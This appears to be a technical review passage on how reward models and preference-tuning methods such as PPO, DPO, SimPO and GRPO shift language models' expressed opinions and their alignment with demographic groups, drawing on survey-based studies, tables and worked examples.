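PPO, unlike DPO, needs a separate reward model, so the two methods could teach different opinions from the same feedback if reward models add biases of their own. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) considers an idealised reward model with unlimited data and capacity, in which any systematic bias in the scores comes from the people who gave the feedback. DPO would learn the same bias. A real reward model can pick up further bias from its base model, from having too little data, or from how it scores answers that nobody compared.

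### Survey answers scored by reward models

Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, put survey questions to seven open reward models. For each of 493 OpinionQA questions, Elle showed the reward model the question, the list of options and one option as the answer, and repeated this for every option. A softmax then turned the rewards into an opinion distribution:

$$P(c) = \frac{e^{r(c)}}{\sum_{c'} e^{r(c')}}$$

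Here $r(c)$ is the reward for option $c$, and the sum runs over all the options. Elle used OpinionQA's Wasserstein measure to compare the result with the answers of 60 US demographic groups. A second test used the Jensen-Shannon measure and PRISM, a dataset of conversations in which people from many countries gave feedback on language models' answers.

The seven models ranked the OpinionQA groups in a similar order, with a mean Spearman correlation of 0.67 between pairs of models (1 would be identical rankings). They best matched the opinions of people from the American South and people with less formal education. People with incomes below $30,000 also ranked high, while groups with more extreme political ideologies ranked low.

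The models agreed much more on some attributes than on others. The correlation was 0.91 for income groups and 0.83 for political parties, but only 0.45 for regions and 0.42 for levels of education. The Southern, less-educated profile is therefore based on two attributes on which the models agreed less.

Absolute scores depended mostly on the reward model. On PRISM, the match with all respondents together ranged from 0.732 for the Beaver reward model to 0.930 for a 7-billion-parameter model from OpenAssistant. Elle argues that the rankings matter more because reward models with the same preference rankings would train the same language model. However, PPO's objective also depends on the size of the gaps between rewards, and two reward models can rank demographic groups alike without ranking the answers alike.

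### Why the profile differs from that of tuned models

Language models tuned on human feedback had tended to move towards the opinions of liberal, educated and wealthy people, almost the opposite profile. One possible reason for the difference is the softmax, which gives the distribution that PPO would reach with $\beta = 1$ if the language model started with equal probability on every option. Developers usually set $\beta$ much lower, which makes the tuned model's answers far more concentrated.

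This can change which group ranks first. Suppose a reward model scores four ordered options 0.3, 0.1, −0.1 and −0.3. One group's answers are split 40, 30, 20 and 10% across the options, and those of a more united group are split 70, 20, 10 and 0%.

| Distribution from the same rewards | Option shares | Score with the divided group | Score with the united group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax of the rewards | 33, 27, 22, 18% | 0.92 | 0.72 |
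| PPO's optimum at β = 0.1, from an even start | 86, 12, 2, under 1% | 0.72 | 0.92 |

Nearly even distributions would produce roughly the profile that Elle found. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues had shown that such distributions most closely match groups whose own answers are evenly spread, which in these surveys include poorer people and political moderates. A simple check would be to give every option the same probability and see whether the same groups score highest. If they did, the agreement between the seven models would be weak evidence of what they reward.

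Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, used pairs of statements instead of survey options. GPT-3.5 wrote 13,855 pairs, each with one left-leaning and one right-leaning statement on the same topic and in a similar style. Three open reward models all gave the left-leaning statements higher scores on average. One of them, UltraRM-13B, is also among the seven in Elle's study, so the choice of models can't be the only reason the two studies' results differ. That makes the method of measurement a more likely cause.

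The political lean varied by topic. In a regression that combined the three models, left-leaning statements about climate change scored 1.37 points higher than right-leaning ones, while right-leaning statements about taxation scored 0.13 points higher. A language model wrote all the statements, so some of the gap could come from how well it wrote each side's statements.

The age and quality of the reward models may also matter. Elle ran the tests in 2024, on models that are now old. In a separate test of stereotypes, three of the seven were about as likely to give the top score to an absurd, unrelated sentence as to either of two relevant ones. The unrelated sentence after "He is an Arab from the Middle East" was about a dog wanting a walk. Survey scores from models that make this mistake are weak evidence of any opinion. Telling the reward models which group to answer for also hardly changed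 their scores.

### Slants that the annotators did not supply

Fulay and colleagues also trained reward models on facts instead of preferences. They started from base models of three sizes and used four datasets of true and false statements, such as science questions with right and wrong answers. Political content made up at most about 2% of any dataset, and they removed it before training. Still, 11 of the 12 combinations of model and dataset scored left-leaning statements higher on average than right-leaning ones, and larger models usually favoured them more strongly.

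A simple model that saw only short word sequences showed a similar lean on one dataset but no clear relationship on the other three, so writing style probably explains only part of the result. Fulay and colleagues could not explain the rest. The result means that a reward model used for PPO can acquire a political slant from data in which nobody expressed a political preference. The researchers did not test whether DPO on the same facts would have the same effect.

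The base model is one plausible source of a reward model's opinions. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) had reward models score every token in their vocabularies as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Two of the models came from the same developer and were trained on the same preference data, but one was built on Google's Gemma and the other on Meta's Llama. The highest-scoring answers were versions of "Love" for the Gemma model and "Freedom" for the Llama model.

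Ten leading reward models differed consistently by base model across 54 versions of the question. Those built on Llama gave relatively high scores to words about individual achievement, such as "success", while those built on Gemma gave them to words about relationships, such as "friends". The base models' token probabilities differed in the same way before any tuning.

Christian and colleagues then trained their own reward models with identical data and settings. The gap between Llama and Gemma narrowed early in training, then stopped shrinking about a third of the way through. In runs with different amounts of data, roughly 100,000 preference pairs largely removed the gap, but a reward model built on Alibaba's Qwen still differed from both. Another team's reward models, trained with a method that preserves more of the base model, still had a large gap after more than 630,000 pairs.

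In PPO, a base model's values can influence the result through both the reference model and the reward model. These two can be built on different base models, so a developer who tunes Llama against a reward model built on Gemma might give the tuned model some of Gemma's values. DPO has no separate reward model through which a second set of values could enter. Its implicit reward starts at zero for every answer, although what the model learns still depends on its internal representations. Christian and colleagues measured one-word answers and broad values, so their results don't show which party or demographic group would benefit.

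Reward models may also inherit a language bias from the models they are built on. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) found that reward models often scored cultural questions inconsistently when the prompt language changed. A reward model built on Qwen was most consistent in Chinese, while those built on Llama and Gemma favoured English. The proposed explanation is the mix of languages in pretraining, but this remains a hypothesis because the reward models also differed in other ways.

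### A bias that barely reached the language model

A slant in the reward model matters only if PPO passes it on to the language model. Ryan and colleagues tested whether it does with Starling, for which both the reward model and the language model tuned against it are public. They collected 554 questions about countries from the Reddit forum AskReddit, such as "Which country has the best flag?" They had ChatGPT write an answer template for each question, checked the templates by hand, filled in the names of 181 countries and ranked the countries by the reward each answer received. For questions where being the answer reflects badly on a country, they reversed the ranking.

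Averaged over all questions, the reward model ranked only Morocco above the United States. Its ranking of the roughly 20 countries in Gallup's polls of US adults had a Spearman correlation of 0.926 with Americans' ranking in 2017 and 0.849 with their ranking in 2023. But its preferences varied widely between questions. The United Kingdom ranked highest of the countries in both polls, yet its average position was only 67.6 out of 181, where random scores would give 91. North Korea ranked lowest, at 152.1.

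Ryan and colleagues ranked the countries for each language model by the probability it gave the same answers. The ranking from Starling's language model was much like that of its base model, Mistral, and correlated poorly with that of its own reward model. They conclude that rewards have little influence on a language model's views about subjects that don't come up during tuning. In PPO, the reward model scores only the language model's answers to tuning prompts. If no prompt elicits an opinion about countries, the reward model's views on them are never used, and the language model largely keeps those of its base model.

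This explanation is plausible, but the test could have missed a small shift towards the reward model's ranking. The weak correlation rules out only a strong transfer of that ranking. In theory, the reward determines how much PPO changes each answer's probability, so the final ranking also reflects the starting model, including how common a country's name is in ordinary text. Comparing the reward with the change in each answer's probability would be a better test.

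Starling is also a single case. Ryan and colleagues did not test their explanation by adding country questions to the tuning prompts and running PPO again. A short training run or a strong penalty for moving away from the reference model would also explain why the trained model inherited so little of the reward model's opinions.

The DPO models in the same comparison, Zephyr and Tülu 2, also stayed close to the rankings of their base models, so neither PPO nor DPO seems to have changed much on these questions. The reward model's strong preferences would have been a poor guide to how the two methods differed in practice.

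### When a reward does change opinions

Rewards can have a large effect when the tuning prompts are political. In *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) built a reward as a weighted sum of scores on separate criteria, such as how far an answer argues for a liberal or a conservative position. They could therefore raise the weight on conservative arguments and lower the weight on liberal ones by the same amount.

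Each language model was trained with SFT on the highest-scoring of several candidate answers to each prompt. Every run used the same prompts and candidates, and only the scoring weights changed. As the weight on conservative arguments rose, all three models tested gave more conservative answers, even on political topics left out of training. The trained models' positions spanned a range comparable to that among existing models.

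This suggests a less strict version of Ryan and colleagues' explanation, in which a reward can influence a model's answers to questions that never appear in tuning if related questions do. But Gaebler and colleagues deliberately changed the political reward and trained on selected answers rather than with PPO. An accidental slant in an ordinary reward model could have a much weaker effect.

In a test with gender-biased preference labels, standard reward models largely reproduced the bias. Reward models restricted to the written criteria passed much less of it on to the trained model.

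### How DPO's implicit reward handles new answers

DPO also faces the problem of generalisation. A finished DPO model has an implicit reward, which is how much more probable it makes an answer than the reference model does. This implicit reward can rank any two answers, just as an explicit reward model can. An explicit reward model may give high scores to answers that the language model does not learn to give, but DPO has no such gap because the implicit reward is calculated from the language model's own probabilities. If the implicit reward generalises badly to a new political question, the model's answers to that question change accordingly.

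Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, trained an explicit reward model and DPO's implicit reward model on the same preference data. The two were about equally accurate at picking the preferred answer on new examples from the same dataset. On other datasets, the explicit model was more accurate in over 90% of comparisons, usually by a small margin. The implicit model was 3% less accurate on average and 7% at worst.

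Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) trace the gap to wording in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* Their experiment closely resembles an opinion survey, with prompts that asked a model whether it agreed with a statement. The chosen answers were four wordings of agreement, and the rejected answers were four wordings of disagreement. Both kinds of reward model learned to rank these answers perfectly. When they paraphrased the answers, the explicit reward models still ranked all of them correctly, while the implicit ones were right only 2% of the time.

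An accuracy of 2% is much worse than guessing, so the implicit rewards had moved in the wrong direction for the new wordings. The mathematics suggests why. An explicit reward model calculates its score from a vector $h$, the network's internal summary of the prompt and answer. If training adjusts only this last calculation, one step on a preference pair changes the reward of a new answer by

$$\Delta r(y_{\text{new}}) = \eta\, g\, \big\langle h_{\text{new}},\, h_c - h_r \big\rangle$$

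Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, $g$ is a positive number that is larger when the model ranks the pair wrongly, and the angle brackets denote an inner product. The vectors $h_c$ and $h_r$ belong to the chosen and rejected answers. A paraphrase of the chosen answer tends to have a similar vector, so its reward rises too.

The implicit reward depends on the probability of each token. Making "yes" more likely as the first word takes probability away from other first words, including "absolutely". Training on one way of agreeing can therefore lower the reward for another.

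Real preference data contains more varied wording, and there the gap was smaller. Razin and colleagues trained both kinds of reward on UltraFeedback, a dataset of general chat answers, using six language models. These are the average accuracies:

| Test data | Explicit reward | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|
| New examples from UltraFeedback | 0.752 | 0.646 |
| The same examples, paraphrased or translated | 0.665 | 0.602 |
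| Mathematics and code | 0.621 | 0.720 |

The implicit reward did better on mathematics and code, so explicit reward models don't generalise better to all new questions. Political questions are new in subject, but their answers are still ordinary prose, so they are more like the chat and summarisation data on which Lin and colleagues found a small advantage for explicit rewards. However, neither study tested political survey questions.

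More recent work suggests the same about differences in users' tastes. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) tested whether reward models could pick, from several answers, the one in the style a user had asked for, such as a formal legal definition or a casual explanation for teenagers. Tülu 3's explicit reward model chose correctly between two answers 62.7% of the time, compared with 55.4% for the implicit reward of its DPO version. Guessing would give 50%, so both often missed preferences that the prompt had made clear. The test covered style, not the opinions of demographic groups.

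The two kinds of reward also respond differently to inconsistent preference labels. *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (2026) describes training both on randomised labels, which contain no pattern to learn. DPO memorised the labels, and its training loss fell close to zero at every value of $\beta$ tested, while the explicit reward model's loss stayed near the level of random guessing.

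If each pair has only one label, political disagreement among annotators can look much like random voting in the training data, even though the votes are not random. This supports the theoretical prediction that DPO would sharpen a model more than PPO in that case. But even a reward model that learned the average vote would not by itself make the tuned model representative, because PPO at a low $\beta$ magnifies any majority.

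## PPO, DPO and SimPO trained on the same preference pairs

*Value Drifts*, by Bhatia and colleagues, is the most direct published test of whether the algorithm itself changes a model's opinions. They ran PPO, DPO and SimPO from the same starting models.

They began with four base models: Llama 3 with 3 and 8 billion parameters, and Qwen3 with 4 and 8 billion. They trained each one separately on WildChat (about 256,000 examples) and on Alpaca (about 47,000), then preference-tuned the resulting SFT models. For PPO, they trained a reward model on the same pairs that DPO and SimPO used directly.

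### Scoring a stance

The test questions, called V-PRISM, come from PRISM, the dataset of conversations with people from many countries. PRISM contains 8,100 opening prompts on subjects that participants cared about, but many are statements or requests for facts. Bhatia and colleagues had GPT-4o turn the prompts into questions, grouped the questions by subject, and kept 11 topics on which people's values clearly differ, such as abortion, immigration and the death penalty. After removing factual questions, they sampled 50 from each topic, for 550 in total.

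A model writes five answers to each question. GPT-4o then assigns each answer probabilities for the labels support, neutral and oppose. Averaging these probabilities over all the answers on a topic gives the model's stance distribution, for instance 30% support, 60% neutral and 10% oppose on immigration.

The main measure, drift magnitude, is the change in one of these three numbers over a stage of training. If support for immigration rises from 30% to 45%, the drift magnitude is +0.15. A second measure, drift time, is the fraction of the stage that passes before a stance comes close to its highest or lowest value.

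The labels seem consistent, since Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed with GPT-4o on 93% of the 25,000 answers that both labelled. But both models could misread an answer in the same way. On the topic of racism, "support" should mean supporting racism, and SFT on Alpaca raised the support score by 0.13 in the smaller Llama model. It seems more likely that the labellers counted some answers in favour of fighting racism as support for the topic than that SFT made the model more supportive of racism, so the racism scores deserve little weight.

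### How much SFT had already changed

SFT on WildChat made the smaller Llama model more neutral on every topic. The increase ranged from 0.14 on racism to 0.73 on abortion, and nearly all of it came within the first 9% of training. Bhatia and colleagues attribute this to GPT-3.5, which generated WildChat's answers and often did not take sides. SFT on Alpaca changed neutrality much less.

They conclude that SFT is the main source of a model's expressed values. Recent work on other models partly supports this. Google DeepMind's interpretability team applied only SFT to the pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, then compared them with the production models, which had gone through further stages such as reinforcement learning. The two versions behaved similarly on tests of ethical dilemmas, harmful requests and cheating at a coding task. The team warns against extending this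 result to other model families, and its tests covered safety rather than opinions.

Results from the open model Olmo allow for a larger effect from preference tuning. In *where do llm values come from*, a language model judged how strongly Olmo's answers favoured each of two competing values, and the researchers used these comparisons to rank the values. The ranking changed considerably during both the SFT and DPO stages of instruction training, and much less during later reinforcement learning. However, a summary from MATS, a research training programme in AI safety, attributes most of Olmo's value change over DPO to the model refusing less often. A model that starts answering questions it used to decline will appear to have acquired values, even if it would always have given those answers when pressed.

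### Ordinary preference data

Bhatia and colleagues first ran the three methods on UltraFeedback and on HH-RLHF, a dataset of human judgements about helpful and harmless answers. They used 60,908 pairs from each. They report "minimal to no value drift" and add that DPO caused slightly more change than the other two. These are the drift magnitudes for UltraFeedback, apparently for the smaller Llama model after SFT on WildChat:

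| Topic | Method | Support | Neutral | Oppose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | PPO | +0.05 | −0.05 | +0.01 |
| | DPO | +0.07 | −0.13 | +0.06 |
| | SimPO | +0.11 | −0.10 | 0.00 |
| Immigration | PPO | +0.11 | −0.10 | 0.00 |
| | DPO | +0.02 | −0.12 | +0.10 |
| | SimPO | +0.18 | −0.17 | −0.01 |
| Climate change action | PPO | +0.20 | −0.18 | −0.01 |
| | DPO | +0.01 | −0.10 | +0.10 |
| | SimPO | +0.27 | −0.24 | −0.03 |

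"Minimal" is a fair description of the results on abortion, where SFT had raised neutrality by 0.73 and no method lowered it by more than 0.13. It doesn't fit the results on climate change, where SFT had raised neutrality by 0.25 and PPO reversed about 70% of that increase and SimPO nearly all of it.

The remark about DPO also applies only to abortion. Averaged over the three topics, PPO and DPO each moved about 0.12 of the probability from one stance to another, and SimPO moved nearly 0.19.

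All three methods made the model less neutral on every topic, as happened with Olmo, but PPO and DPO shifted its answers in different directions, which the size of the drift alone doesn't show. Under PPO and SimPO, the lost neutral answers became supportive ones. Under DPO, they became mostly opposing ones on immigration and climate change, and split about evenly on abortion.

Some of the difference could be chance. The table has no error bars, and each figure is an average over 50 questions. If the change on individual questions had a standard deviation of 0.4, a topic's average would have a standard error of about 0.06. DPO's 0.10 would then be within the range of noise, but PPO's 0.20 on climate change would not. Training with a different random seed might also change the result.

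The difference, if it is real, doesn't seem to come from PPO's reward model. Open reward models tend to score left-leaning statements on climate change well above right-leaning ones, but SimPO has no reward model and increased support even more than PPO did. PPO's training on fresh samples can't be the reason either, because SimPO and DPO are both offline and still moved in different directions. PPO and SimPO did share a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷, while DPO's was 20 times as high, at 1 × 10⁻⁵.

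### Why ordinary pairs teach few opinions

Bhatia and colleagues suspected that the small drifts came from the data. They searched the preference datasets for examples similar to the V-PRISM questions and had GPT-4o label the stance of each. The chosen and rejected answers had nearly the same mix of stances and often differed only in style or tone. They call the difference in stance between the two sides of a pair its value gap.

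Pairs with no value gap favour neither stance, so any change in the model's opinions would have to come from something else the judges rewarded, such as giving a direct answer.

### Pairs that disagree on purpose

To test this explanation, the researchers built a dataset with the largest value gap they could. They took 9,453 prompts from UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF on the 11 topics and instructed Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct to write two answers to each, one strongly supporting a value and one opposing it. They labelled the supporting answer as chosen in one version of the dataset and as rejected in the other.

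The three methods gave very different results on immigration for the smaller Llama model after training on WildChat. When the chosen answers supported immigration, DPO raised support by 0.53 and SimPO raised it by 0.15, while PPO changed it by 0.00. When the chosen answers opposed immigration, PPO lowered support by only 0.02 but raised opposition by 0.08.

In the second case, opposition rose by 0.46 after DPO, while neutrality fell by 0.40 and support fell by 0.06, according to the full results in the paper's appendix. The paper's text mistakenly reports the 0.46 as a rise in support, which would mean that DPO had taught the opposite of its labels.

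Bhatia and colleagues describe DPO as strongly amplifying opinions that the SFT model already held and shifting others without making them dominant. Their full results fit this description less well than the immigration example does. When the chosen answers expressed opposition, DPO raised opposition to abortion by 0.90 and to the death penalty by 0.81. Opposition also rose by more than 0.5 on three other topics, and any stance that gains more than 0.5 must end up with most of the probability.

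The next table averages the results over all 11 topics. Each figure measures how far the model moved toward the stance of the chosen answers, so a higher figure means the model learned more from the preference labels.

| Starting model | Chosen answers | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 3B after WildChat | support | 0.00 | 0.42 | 0.17 |
| Llama 3 3B after WildChat | oppose | 0.05 | 0.49 | 0.01 |
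| Qwen3 4B after WildChat | support | −0.02 | 0.44 | 0.15 |
| Qwen3 4B after WildChat | oppose | 0.01 | 0.23 | 0.00 |
| Llama 3 3B or Qwen3 4B after Alpaca | support | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.02 |
| Llama 3 3B or Qwen3 4B after Alpaca | oppose | 0.36 | 0.27 | 0.02 |

DPO taught Qwen support about twice as well as opposition, but it taught Llama opposition slightly better. Part of the reason is that Llama probably already opposed the death penalty and racism, but leaving out these two topics only makes its averages nearly equal, at 0.48 for support and 0.49 for opposition. DPO therefore clearly amplified existing opinions only in Qwen. SimPO showed that pattern in both models, as it hardly ever taught opposition.

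The paper's explanation is that DPO's training signal is strongest when the SFT model already gives the chosen answer a high probability. This is also doubtful, because every pair starts with the same weight in DPO's loss, when the model and the reference model are still identical. A simpler explanation is that equal learning can look unequal when measured in probabilities. Multiplying the odds of a stance by 7.4 raises its probability from 30% to 76%, but from 2% to only 13%. PPO should show the same effect.

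DPO's results for Qwen on climate change show probability moving to answers that the data didn't contain. When the chosen answers expressed opposition, support fell by 0.37, but opposition rose by only 0.08. Neutrality rose by 0.28, although the researchers hadn't asked for neutral answers in any pair. The model had learned to avoid the rejected answers more than to imitate the chosen ones.

After preference tuning on the opposed pairs, the smaller Llama model did about as well on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, as it had after SFT on WildChat, so these large changes do not mean that DPO damaged the models.

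### Where PPO did move

The last two rows of the table contradict the paper's summary that PPO largely preserves what the model learned in SFT. When the starting model was trained with SFT on Alpaca and the chosen answers expressed opposition, PPO moved the model by 0.36 on average, more than DPO did. PPO had the larger effect on eight of the 11 topics, including economic and social policy (0.54) and immigration (0.37).

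It is unclear which model produced these figures. The appendix has one table for Llama and one for Qwen after Alpaca, and all 198 drift magnitudes are identical, although the drift times differ. Two models would not agree so exactly, so one set is almost certainly a copying error. The result should count as evidence from only one model, and someone should check it against the original runs before relying on it.

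If the figures are right for either model, a plausible explanation is that PPO learns only from differences in reward between the answers it samples. After training on WildChat, a model writes mostly neutral answers on topics such as abortion, which all earn similar rewards and give PPO little to reinforce. After training on Alpaca, the model takes sides more often, so some of its answers will score much higher than others. This doesn't fully explain why PPO then did so little to teach the model to express support. Perhaps most of its answers were already supportive, which would again make the rewards similar.

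For the Llama model after WildChat, it is just as puzzling that PPO had a larger effect in the first experiment. PPO raised support for climate action by 0.20 on UltraFeedback, where stance hardly mattered, but by only 0.05 on pairs that always rewarded support. For immigration, the increases were 0.11 and 0.00. So a small value gap can't explain why PPO had so little effect. It can explain DPO's small effect on UltraFeedback, since DPO raised support for immigration by 0.02 there and by 0.53 on the opposed pairs.

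PPO may not have trained for long enough in the second experiment. Both experiments ran for three passes over the data in batches of 32, which is roughly 5,700 updates for UltraFeedback and 890 for the opposed pairs.

### The algorithm or its settings

Bhatia and colleagues attribute PPO's small drifts to its penalty for moving away from the reference model, which keeps the trained model's values close to those of the SFT model. They tested this by varying the penalty's strength, β. The model stayed close to its starting stances with a large β and drifted comparatively more with a smaller one, so at least part of the difference from DPO depends on a setting that developers choose.

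The penalty in the main experiment, 0.05, looks too weak to explain the result alone. Suppose the model supports immigration in 30% of its answers and PPO at its optimum would raise that to 32%. By the formula for the optimum, supportive answers would have to score only 0.005 higher than the others. A reward model with so small a gap would give the supportive answer a 50.1% chance of being chosen by the judge, although the judge always chooses it in these pairs. The reward model might have learned to prefer supportive answers to opposing ones while scoring neutral answers almost as highly. Otherwise, PPO must have stopped well short of its optimum.

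The learning rates support the same conclusion. PPO used the Adam optimiser, with which the size of each update depends mainly on the learning rate. If DPO used a similar optimiser, as is usual, its updates could have been up to 20 times as large as PPO's.

SimPO gives some support to this explanation, since it had the same low learning rate as PPO and also moved less than DPO. The researchers first suspected its margin, γ, but changing γ made little difference. Training also seems to have ended before SimPO finished shifting, and a longer run or a higher learning rate would probably have moved it further. When the chosen answers expressed support, DPO peaked about halfway through training on most topics. SimPO took at least 90% of the run to peak on five of the 11 topics, and on immigration it was still rising at the end. (The paper's text gives SimPO's drift time on immigration as 0.34,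 but the appendix gives 1.00.)

A low learning rate can't fully explain PPO's results, though, if its large movements after Alpaca are real, because those runs used the same learning rate and penalty. The starting model, the penalty and the learning rate probably all matter, and these experiments don't separate their effects from the algorithm's. A fairer test would compare models that had moved equally far from the reference model.

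The β study for DPO also needs a correction. The paper says a smaller β leads to less drift because the model stays closer to the reference model, but the formula it gives for DPO's implicit reward implies the reverse. To create a difference of 1 between two answers' implicit rewards, training must multiply the odds of one over the other by about 7 when β is 0.5, but by about 22,000 when β is 0.1. A smaller β therefore lets the model move further from the reference model before the loss becomes small.

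A smaller β could still produce less drift in a short run. Under plain gradient descent, DPO's first updates are proportional to β, so a smaller β makes them smaller, although Adam mostly cancels this effect. The researchers plotted results for one model on three topics, and the pattern they saw may be real. If so, it would result from stopping early and wouldn't be a reason to lower β to preserve a model's opinions.

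### Other comparisons of PPO and DPO

PPO also moved less than DPO in a test unrelated to opinions. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 3 7B with several methods on the same preference pairs in *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*. PPO and GRPO used a reward model trained on the pairs that DPO learned from directly. The researchers scored summaries of Reddit posts by how often a language model preferred them to human summaries, and answers to prompts about cybercrime by the share that a moderation tool did not flag as unsafe.

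| Training | Llama: summaries preferred | OLMo: answers not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 61.6% | 42.5% |
| SFT, then PPO | 62.5% | 36.6% |
| SFT, then GRPO | 67.9% | 45.0% |
| SFT, then DPO | 87.7% | 82.7% |

A second team has now found that PPO kept the model close to its starting point while DPO changed it a great deal. GRPO also made only modest changes, which suggests that methods using a reward model and fresh samples learn more slowly in runs of this size. It doesn't show that their changes would stay modest with more training. The choice of data could matter more than the choice of method. When the researchers tested Llama on news articles, the best model had gone through SFT on a larger model's summaries, without preference tuning.

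PPO and DPO produced more similar results on social bias, which is closer to opinion. In *BiasGRPO*, Reddy, Yang and Zhai (2026) trained Phi-2, a small Microsoft model, to write less prejudiced text, using PPO, GRPO and a variant of DPO with an extra safeguard against overfitting. All three methods used the same 20,999 prompts and initial learning rate of 10⁻⁶. PPO and DPO both moderately improved results on tests of toxic language and stereotyping, and GRPO did best on every test.

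PPO made progress comparable to DPO's at an equal learning rate, which hints, though only weakly, that settings explain some of the difference in *Value Drifts*. The two methods learned from different judgements. DPO used pairs of good and bad answers to the prompts, while Reddy and colleagues trained the reward model for PPO and GRPO on other sentences, which language models had ranked by bias. Some of those sentences came from BBQ, a set of questions about stereotypes that was also one of the final tests, so PPO and GRPO may have had an advantage on it.

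PPO's reward also varied much more during training than GRPO's, with an average standard deviation of 0.143 compared with 0.067, and PPO's value model hardly improved. Reddy and colleagues argue that value models work poorly when there is no single right answer, as is also true of political questions. If they are right, some of PPO's weak results on opinions may be specific to PPO, and GRPO's results would predict them poorly.

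None of these comparisons measures how closely a model's answers match those of demographic groups. Liu and colleagues measure this for DPO and GRPO. *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback* (2026) measures it for DPO, using feedback built from the OpinionQA answers of Democrats and Republicans.

### From a stance to a group

V-PRISM has no data on how demographic groups answer its questions, so its stances can't be turned into group scores. It also treats all opposition to immigration as one stance, even though groups that share the stance may hold it for different reasons, such as wages or culture.

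An invented example shows what the missing step could reveal. Suppose that the SFT model's answers on immigration are 35% supportive, 60% neutral and 5% opposed. Suppose also that 60% of Democrats support immigration, 20% are neutral and 20% oppose it, and that Republicans are the reverse. The drifts that Bhatia and colleagues measured on UltraFeedback, adjusted slightly for rounding, would then give these scores on OpinionQA's measure:

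| Model | Support, neutral, oppose | Score with Democrats | Score with Republicans | Democrats, no neutral option | Republicans, no neutral option |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After SFT | 35, 60, 5% | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.88 | 0.38 |
| After PPO | 46, 49, 5% | 0.86 | 0.60 | 0.85 | 0.35 |
| After DPO | 37, 48, 15% | 0.86 | 0.69 | 0.96 | 0.54 |

When a neutral option is available, PPO and DPO bring the model equally close to Democrats, but PPO moves it further from Republicans while DPO moves it closer to them. The gap between the model's closeness to Democrats and to Republicans grows from 0.15 to 0.26 under PPO, but only to 0.17 under DPO. Shifts that looked minimal when measured as stances could change how well the model represents one party.

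The last two columns show how the same models would answer a survey that offers only support and opposition, assuming each model keeps the same odds between the two. The Democratic lead is 0.50 both before and after PPO, and it falls to 0.42 after DPO. PPO's shift towards Democrats disappears because it came from turning neutral answers into supportive ones, and this survey has no neutral option. In both formats, the model leans further towards Democrats after PPO than after DPO, but whether either method increased the lean depends on the format.

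These scores depend on the invented starting point and on how the two parties answer. Real scores would be fairly easy to obtain, since Bhatia and colleagues have said they will release their tuned models. Asking the PPO, DPO and SimPO versions the OpinionQA questions would give the first scores by demographic group for models trained on the same pairs, though the unequal learning rates would remain a problem.

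## DPO and GRPO trained on controlled mixtures of group opinions

Liu and colleagues trained models on survey answers from two groups, mixed in known proportions, and then counted how often each model's answers matched each group's. They compared DPO with GRPO, which samples new answers during training, as PPO does. But GRPO's reward in this study came from a fixed rule, which limits how far the results apply to PPO.

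### Eleven mixtures and five training paths

The experiments cover three pairs of groups: Democrats and Republicans, college graduates and people with no more than a high school education, and evangelical Protestants and everyone else. For each pair, Liu and colleagues used only the OpinionQA questions on which the two groups' majority answers differ. This left 200 questions for party, 156 for education and 104 for religion.

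They trained on half of these questions and held out the other half. Because 100 questions make a small training set, they had a language model reword each one in 25 ways, which gave 2,500 training examples for party. The "covered" test set contains the training questions in their original wording, and the "uncovered" test set contains the held-out questions.

One group's share of the data then varied from 0 to 100% in steps of 10 points. With 70% Democratic data, SFT trains the model on the Democrats' majority answer in 70% of examples and on the Republicans' in the rest. DPO uses both answers in every example, and the Democratic one is the chosen answer in 70% of examples. Under GRPO, the model writes eight answers to a prompt. A program picks the Democratic answer as the target with a probability of 70% and rewards the answers that match the target.

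Liu and colleagues trained three base models (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and OLMo 2 7B) in five ways: SFT alone, SFT then DPO, SFT then GRPO, and SFT then both in either order. In the main experiment, every stage before the last used a 50–50 mixture, so any imbalance came from the final stage. DPO and GRPO used the same learning rate, which avoids one of the main problems with *Value Drifts*.

### Agreement and amplification

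Let $p$ be the first group's share of the data, and let $n_1$ and $n_2$ be the numbers of test questions on which the model's most probable answer matches each group's majority answer. The agreement score is

$$\text{Agr}(p) = \frac{n_1}{n_1 + n_2}$$

and the amplification score is

$$\text{Amp}(p) = \begin{cases} \text{Agr}(p) - p & \text{if } p > 0.5 \\ p - \text{Agr}(p) & \text{if } p < 0.5 \end{cases}$$

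Suppose Democrats supply 70% of the data and the trained model matches them on 90 of the 100 questions where it matches either party. Its agreement score is 0.9, and its amplification score is 0.9 − 0.7 = 0.2, out of a possible 0.3. If it matched Democrats on only 60 of those questions, it would still lean Democratic, but its amplification score would be −0.1.

The next table shows the amplification scores in percentage points, averaged over the three models, the three pairs of groups and the eight unequal mixtures from 10 to 90%. The smaller group supplied 25% of the data on average in these mixtures, so the fourth column would show 25% if the models had matched the data exactly.

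| Training path | Amplification, covered questions | Range across models and group pairs | Share of answers siding with the smaller group | Amplification, uncovered questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 15.4 | 13.2 to 17.3 | 9.6% | −5.0 |
| SFT, DPO | 16.5 | 13.6 to 18.0 | 8.5% | −6.6 |
| SFT, GRPO | 8.9 | 1.1 to 15.2 | 16.1% | −7.7 |
| SFT, DPO, GRPO | 4.4 | 0.2 to 8.4 | 20.6% | −10.3 |
| SFT, GRPO, DPO | 12.9 | −5.7 to 17.6 | 12.1% | −8.8 |

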